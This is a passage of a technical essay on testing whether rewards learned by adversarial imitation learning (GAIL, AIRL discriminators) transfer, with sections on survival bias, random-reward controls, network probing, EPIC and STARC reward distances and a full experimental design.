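| Sees joint positions and actions, 100 updates per step | 0.998 | 25.4% |
| 8 weaker updates per step | 0.7–0.8 | about 26% |
| Sees joint positions only, logit reward | 0.78 | 26.2% |
| Same discriminator settings, policy learning rate 25 times as high | not given | 68.8% |

Neither near-perfect discriminator accuracy nor the moderate accuracy that engineers often aim for helped the policy. The runs differ in several settings, cover only one task, and were not repeated with different random seeds. Still, the last two rows suggest that the discriminator with 0.78 accuracy was not the main obstacle, since the same recipe worked once the policy learned faster.

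### Retraining in the original environment

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out that it can mislead in both directions. A correct reward fails if the reinforcement learning algorithm can't optimise it, and a wrong reward passes if its errors don't matter in the test environment. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B, with A still first. An agent that can reach A will go there under either reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent with the learned reward will go to C, the worst of the three.

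Their results show why this test should come before any change to the environment. They trained AIRL in the maze that Fu and colleagues used, froze the rewards and trained new policies with nine random seeds. The table gives average true returns.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
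| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's state-only reward had already failed in the original maze, so its failure in the last column isn't evidence that it can't cope with a moved wall. Fu and colleagues, however, reported near-perfect transfer for a state-only reward in such a maze. Evidently one successful transfer experiment doesn't establish that a method will work in another implementation.

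Frozen discriminators sometimes work as rewards for new agents. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, then froze each reward and used it to train a new agent to steer across a map of hexagonal cells. The agent trained with GAIL's discriminator reached 61.7% of held-out goals, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points over three runs. The agent trained with AIRL's reward reached 59.1%, and a policy that moved at random reached 8.9%. The rewards probably worked partly because their input included the ship's position relative to its goal, so the network didn't have to learn what a goal is.

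The same study shows that which reward ranks best depends on the score. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed complete routes directly from AIRL's reward, the routes were 12 to 14 times too long. A simpler linear reward produced the most realistic routes but was the worst at both predicting the next move and training a new agent. An engineer who cares about fuel would therefore choose a different reward from one who counts only arrivals.

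### New starts and new dynamics

A test with new start states is fair only if the demonstrations, together with some stated assumption, determine what the agent should do there. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes one where they don't. In this task, InitShift, an agent moves down a tree by going left or right twice. The expert starts at the root and goes right both times, to a leaf worth 2. The learner starts one step down on the left, where going left leads to a leaf worth 1 and going right to a leaf worth −1.

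In InitShift, no demonstration passes through the left half of the tree. Over 15 runs, methods whose rewards depended on the action did worse than a random policy, because they had learned to favour going right. Methods with state-only rewards scored close to random. A method that reliably passed would be getting information from outside the demonstrations, so InitShift is useful for detecting leaks in an experiment.

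Two other tasks in the collection have answers that a learner could find. ProcGoal places the agent and its goal at random on a large grid, always ten steps apart, so most start states are new. NoisyObs appends 20 random numbers to the agent's coordinates, and a network that relies on those numbers has learned a spurious feature. Freire and colleagues scored policies that were trained alongside the rewards, so to test transfer, an engineer would have to freeze each reward and train a new policy on it.

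Changes in dynamics usually alter what the existing actions do, but they can also add new actions. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), a search over hundreds of training runs produced a bonus reward for events such as picking up an object or opening a door. The bonus depends on internal "needs" that each event reduces. On one training task, new agents averaged a success rate of 83% over the course of training. When Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs without penalty, the average fell to 14%. This reward came from a search rather than a discriminator, but a frozen discriminator has the same weakness, because nothing in its training data shows that an action added later deserves a low score.

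### A constant reward

If episodes can end early, the sign of the reward alone can teach an agent something. The clearest demonstration is in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), which replaced GAIL's discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so the agent got a reward of −log(1 − 0.5) = 0.69 for every step, whatever it did. On the hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, the agent learned to stay upright and reached a return of about 1,000. This is around a third of the expert's return and more than behavioural cloning achieved, although the agent had no demonstrations.

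This effect is called survival bias, and it can do harm when the task is to finish quickly. In another example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an agent moves from state 1 to state 2, and from there either to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to state 1. The expert goes straight to the goal. Suppose the learner goes back once on the way, so that it takes four steps instead of two. The optimal discriminator then gives these rewards:

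| Step | Expert's occupancy | Learner's occupancy | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives the backward step a reward of zero, but going back lets the agent collect the reward for the first step twice. Using log D instead reverses the bias, because every reward is then negative and the agent gains by ending the episode as soon as it can, even by falling over.

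Both biases arise because the algorithm implicitly gives zero reward for everything after the end of an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. If the learner reaches it sooner than the expert does, D is low there, so falling over lowers the learner's return. On a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly, GAIL's reward without an absorbing state failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while their method learned the task.

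A single absorbing state is a limited remedy because it gives the same reward however the task ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that a task may end in several ways, only some of which are successes.

Orsini and colleagues found the same bias on a larger scale. In five of their ten tasks, longer episodes tend to go with better behaviour. The always-positive reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives on these five, but the advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added. They conclude that much of the learning came from the bias rather than imitation.

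Two of the diagnostic tasks in *DERAIL* test for this bias directly. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or end the episode early. Each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two of the three GAIL implementations that Freire and colleagues tried matched the expert in the +1 task and did worse than random in the −1 task, and the third did the opposite. All three were supposed to implement the same algorithm, so testing on either task alone would have given the wrong impression of how well GAIL imitates.

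A transfer test should include policies trained on a constant positive reward and others trained on a constant negative reward. A simpler option is to give every episode the same length, because a constant reward then gives every policy the same return.

### A random reward

A policy can appear to improve during training even when the reward carries no information. One run in *TAD* replaced the discriminator's output with random noise, and the success rate in the rollouts collected for training still peaked at 42%, compared with the model's starting rate of 26.2%.

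The two figures aren't directly comparable because the starting figure comes from a fixed evaluation, in which the model always takes its most likely action, while the training rollouts include random variation in the actions. The noise run never had a fixed evaluation. A peak also overstates typical performance when the success rate is noisy. In one of the successful runs with a real discriminator, the success rate in training rollouts moved between 41.8% and 77.0% over 150 steps. The noise run therefore shows that a temporary peak of 42% is no evidence of imitation, but it doesn't show that learned rewards are unnecessary.

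A discriminator frozen at its random initial weights is a stricter control than noise redrawn at every step. No policy can learn to maximise the noise, but the frozen network consistently gives higher reward to some behaviours, and a policy can learn to produce them. In a task such as running forward, a fair share of random networks may happen to reward speed. If the trained discriminator does no better than these, its training hasn't added anything useful.

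### The old policy and the true reward

One baseline is to run the policy trained alongside the discriminator in the changed environment without retraining it. If the policy succeeds there, the change was too mild to test the reward. Fu and colleagues used this baseline for changed dynamics, and Szot and colleagues used it for new goals.

A policy trained on the true reward provides the upper reference point. If that policy also fails, the problem lies in the environment or the training algorithm. *TAD* reports a similar control. At the low learning rate where the discriminator's reward seemed useless, training the model on the expert's own action probabilities, a much richer signal, raised success only to 28.1%. The obstacle was therefore probably the learning rate rather than the discriminator.

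Comparison with a strong reward can also show how limited a success is. Metoyer tested a reward found by search on a task not used in that search. The reward beat all three planned comparisons: no bonus, a novelty bonus and the best reward from a random search. But it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, while a reward that Metoyer had partly written for that task solved it in all 20.

With both ends in place, a score can be expressed as the share of the gap that the frozen reward closes:

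(frozen reward − transferred policy) / (true reward − transferred policy)

Each term is a return under the true reward. The state-only AIRL reward of Fu and colleagues closed 98% of the gap in the maze and 51% on the disabled ant, with GAIL's policy as the transferred policy.

### Probing the network

One can also examine a discriminator without training anything, by changing one feature of its input and recording the output. *KlaskTron-IL* did this with held-out expert data, changing only the peg's distance from the ball, and found a perfect negative rank correlation between that distance and the logit (Spearman −1.0). The expert's own reward included a term for the same distance, so the discriminator had found a relevant feature.

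The policy trained with this discriminator nevertheless drifted to the centre of the board and played passively. It also steered its own peg into the goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for a cloned policy. A rank correlation ignores the size of a change, and the logit fell only from 0.09 to 0.00 over the whole sweep, so D fell from 0.52 to 0.50. If the logit varies by more than that from moment to moment for other reasons, this difference will barely affect the agent.

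The size of the actions is a possible confound. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second in either direction. The learner's limit was 1.0, and it commanded exactly that on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator takes the action as an input, so it could have told the two apart by speed and made little use of information about the ball. But speed alone should allow almost perfect accuracy, and the reported accuracy was 55–60%. The researchers paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the learner's data passed 75%, which may have kept it from using speed fully. They don't claim to know why the policy failed.

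Two further checks would help settle the matter. One is to vary the size of the action while holding the state fixed, and compare the change in the logit with 0.09. The other is to retrain with the learner limited to 0.2 metres per second. If play improves and the logit responds more strongly to the ball, the mismatch in speed was probably the cause.

A sweep measures how the network's output changes as one variable changes while the others stay fixed. Because it doesn't test what a policy would find by changing many variables together, it can show that a reward is bad but not that it is good.

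### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, one can compare it with the learned reward directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards can differ in scale or shaping and still favour the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance to ignore such differences. It first removes any shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

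Here m(x) is the average reward for leaving state x, taken over randomly chosen actions and next states, and M is the average of m over all states. If someone shapes R with a potential Φ, the change in the first term cancels against the changes in the others, so C(R) stays the same. EPIC then samples transitions, computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and converts it into a distance:

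distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In the three-state example, the true reward is +1 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B and 0 for leaving S. With γ = 1 and uniform sampling, m equals the true reward in each state and M is 0. The adjusted true reward is therefore +1 for arriving at A, −1 for arriving at B and 0 for arriving at S. The version shaped with the actual next state already has these values, and its m is 0 everywhere, so the adjustment leaves it unchanged and its distance from the true reward is 0.

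The version stored by action gives +1 for a and −1 for b at S, and 0 elsewhere. Its m is also 0 everywhere, so it doesn't change either. Uniform sampling covers all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, including those that can't occur, so the action carries no information about where the agent arrives. ρ is therefore 0, and the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71.

This result depends on which transitions one samples. The next table keeps the averages m and M uniform but changes the transitions used for the correlation.

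| Transitions in the sample | Correlation | Distance, true reward to action-stored version |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 combinations | 0 | 0.71 |
| Only those possible before a and b swap effects | 1 | 0 |
| Only those possible after the swap | −1 | 1 |

Data from the original environment alone make the action-stored reward look perfect, although after the swap it teaches exactly the wrong choice.

Gleave and colleagues made the same point with a reward they called Mirage. In their maze, Mirage equals the true reward except near a false goal behind the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and practically zero on transitions from the expert, because neither policy often goes near the false goal. On a mixture of the two policies' behaviour, the distance was 0.40. A new policy trained on Mirage scored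 −30.4, as bad as one trained on AIRL's state-action reward.

On the random policy's transitions, the state-only AIRL reward had a distance of 0.57 from the true reward and the state-action version had a distance of 0.78, which correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and −0.20. Rewards learned from labelled examples or from preferences had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and new policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. So in this maze the distance predicted the outcome of retraining, and it takes much less computation than retraining.

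Discriminators pose a problem for EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the averages m and M require the learned reward's value on transitions far from its training data, where a network's output may be arbitrary. It proposes DARD, a method that uses the environment's dynamics when removing the shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

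### What a small EPIC distance leaves open

EPIC comes with a guarantee. If the sampled transitions cover everything the two optimal policies do, the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) × distance

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward and K reflects how thinly the sample covers the transitions that matter. For uniform sampling in the three-state example, K can be as large as 18. At γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ‖R‖ is then 2,880, so only a very small distance guarantees much.

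*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies a deeper problem with EPIC. EPIC's bound grows with ‖R‖, but the loss that matters in practice is the return a policy loses relative to the range it could have achieved. EPIC doesn't bound this relative loss in any environment.

The three-state example can show why. Suppose we add 100 to both the true reward and its exact opposite for moving straight from A to B, which the environment doesn't allow. With γ = 1 and uniform sampling, this shared bonus dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.03. Yet the agent would learn to choose a under one reward and b under the other. Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC can err the other way, giving a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically under any dynamics.

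Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, which use the dynamics of a particular environment. One version fixes a policy π, such as acting at random, and computes how much total reward V(s) it would collect from each state. It then replaces the reward by

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where E averages over the next states that the action really produces. This removes shaping and ignores impossible transitions. Dividing by the overall size removes differences in scale, and an ordinary distance between the results completes the calculation. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment, and that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the achievable range.

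Because STARC depends on the dynamics, an engineer has to compute it in the environment where the reward will be used. In the three-state example, the distance between the true reward and the action-stored version is zero before the swap and as large as possible after it.

On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the return actually lost was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. On a simulated reaching arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and its shaped equivalent was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward, so the ranking was still right. In such an environment, the estimate can help to choose between discriminators, but it can't confirm that one has learned a transferable reward.

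### One complete design

Suppose a simulated arm must move its hand to a cup, and we know the true reward but hide it from the learner. Every episode lasts 200 steps, which rules out survival bias.

The expert provides 100 demonstrations with the cup on the left half of the table: 60 for training, 20 for choosing settings and 20 for the held-out test. If several people recorded them, each person's demonstrations should stay in one group, much as Vaidheeswaran and colleagues kept each ship's voyages together. The new-goal test places the cup on the right half. The dynamics also need a split, because the settings that work best in the source environments may not transfer best, as Gui and Doshi found with the gradient penalty. The engineer may tune the method on an arm with a weakened shoulder motor, but should use the final test, an arm with a locked elbow, only once.

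The test task should be neither too easy nor too hard. Metoyer kept a held-out task only if the better of two simple baselines averaged a success rate between 5% and 85% over training. With the elbow locked, a policy trained on the true reward should succeed, and the transferred policy should do clearly worse. If either condition fails, the engineer should choose another joint to lock before looking at any result from the discriminator.

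The engineer trains 20 discriminators from different random seeds and freezes each at the same preset step. Training 20 policies on a single discriminator would only show how good that one network is. The engineer then uses each discriminator to train one new policy in each of three settings (the original task, the new cup positions and the locked elbow). For comparison, the engineer also trains 20 policies per setting on the true reward and one per setting on each of 20 untrained, frozen discriminators, for a total of 180 new policies. The 20 policies from the adversarial runs are the transferred baseline.

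Many of the transfer experiments in this field used three runs per method. A one-sided rank test comparing two groups of three can't give a p-value below 1/20, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Choosing the best result from a small sample also tends to overestimate its performance. The highest-scoring reward in Metoyer's search scored 0.71 on three seeds per task, but 0.59 on ten new ones. The final test should therefore not reuse the seeds used to choose settings.

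**Training budgets.** In each setting, the engineer measures how many steps a policy trained on the true reward takes to stop improving. Every new policy then trains for twice that many steps, and all runs continue to six times the original number. The engineer scores each policy with a fixed evaluation at these two points, and doesn't use the best score in between. If a policy succeeds only at the second point, the reward is slow to train on rather than wrong, as AIRL's was in one experiment by Szot and colleagues. If it succeeds at the first point and then gets worse, it has learned to exploit the reward.

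**What counts against transfer.** The engineer writes down the thresholds before training the discriminators. They are a matter of judgement, but the following would be reasonable:

- If new policies in the original setting reach less than 80% of the success rate that the true reward gives, the discriminator has failed at retraining, and the other two settings can't show whether it transfers.
- If it passes there but closes less than half of the gap in a changed setting, even in the longer run, that is evidence against transfer to that kind of change.
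- If it closes more than half but doesn't clearly beat the untrained discriminators, the result still counts against it, because its training can't explain the success.
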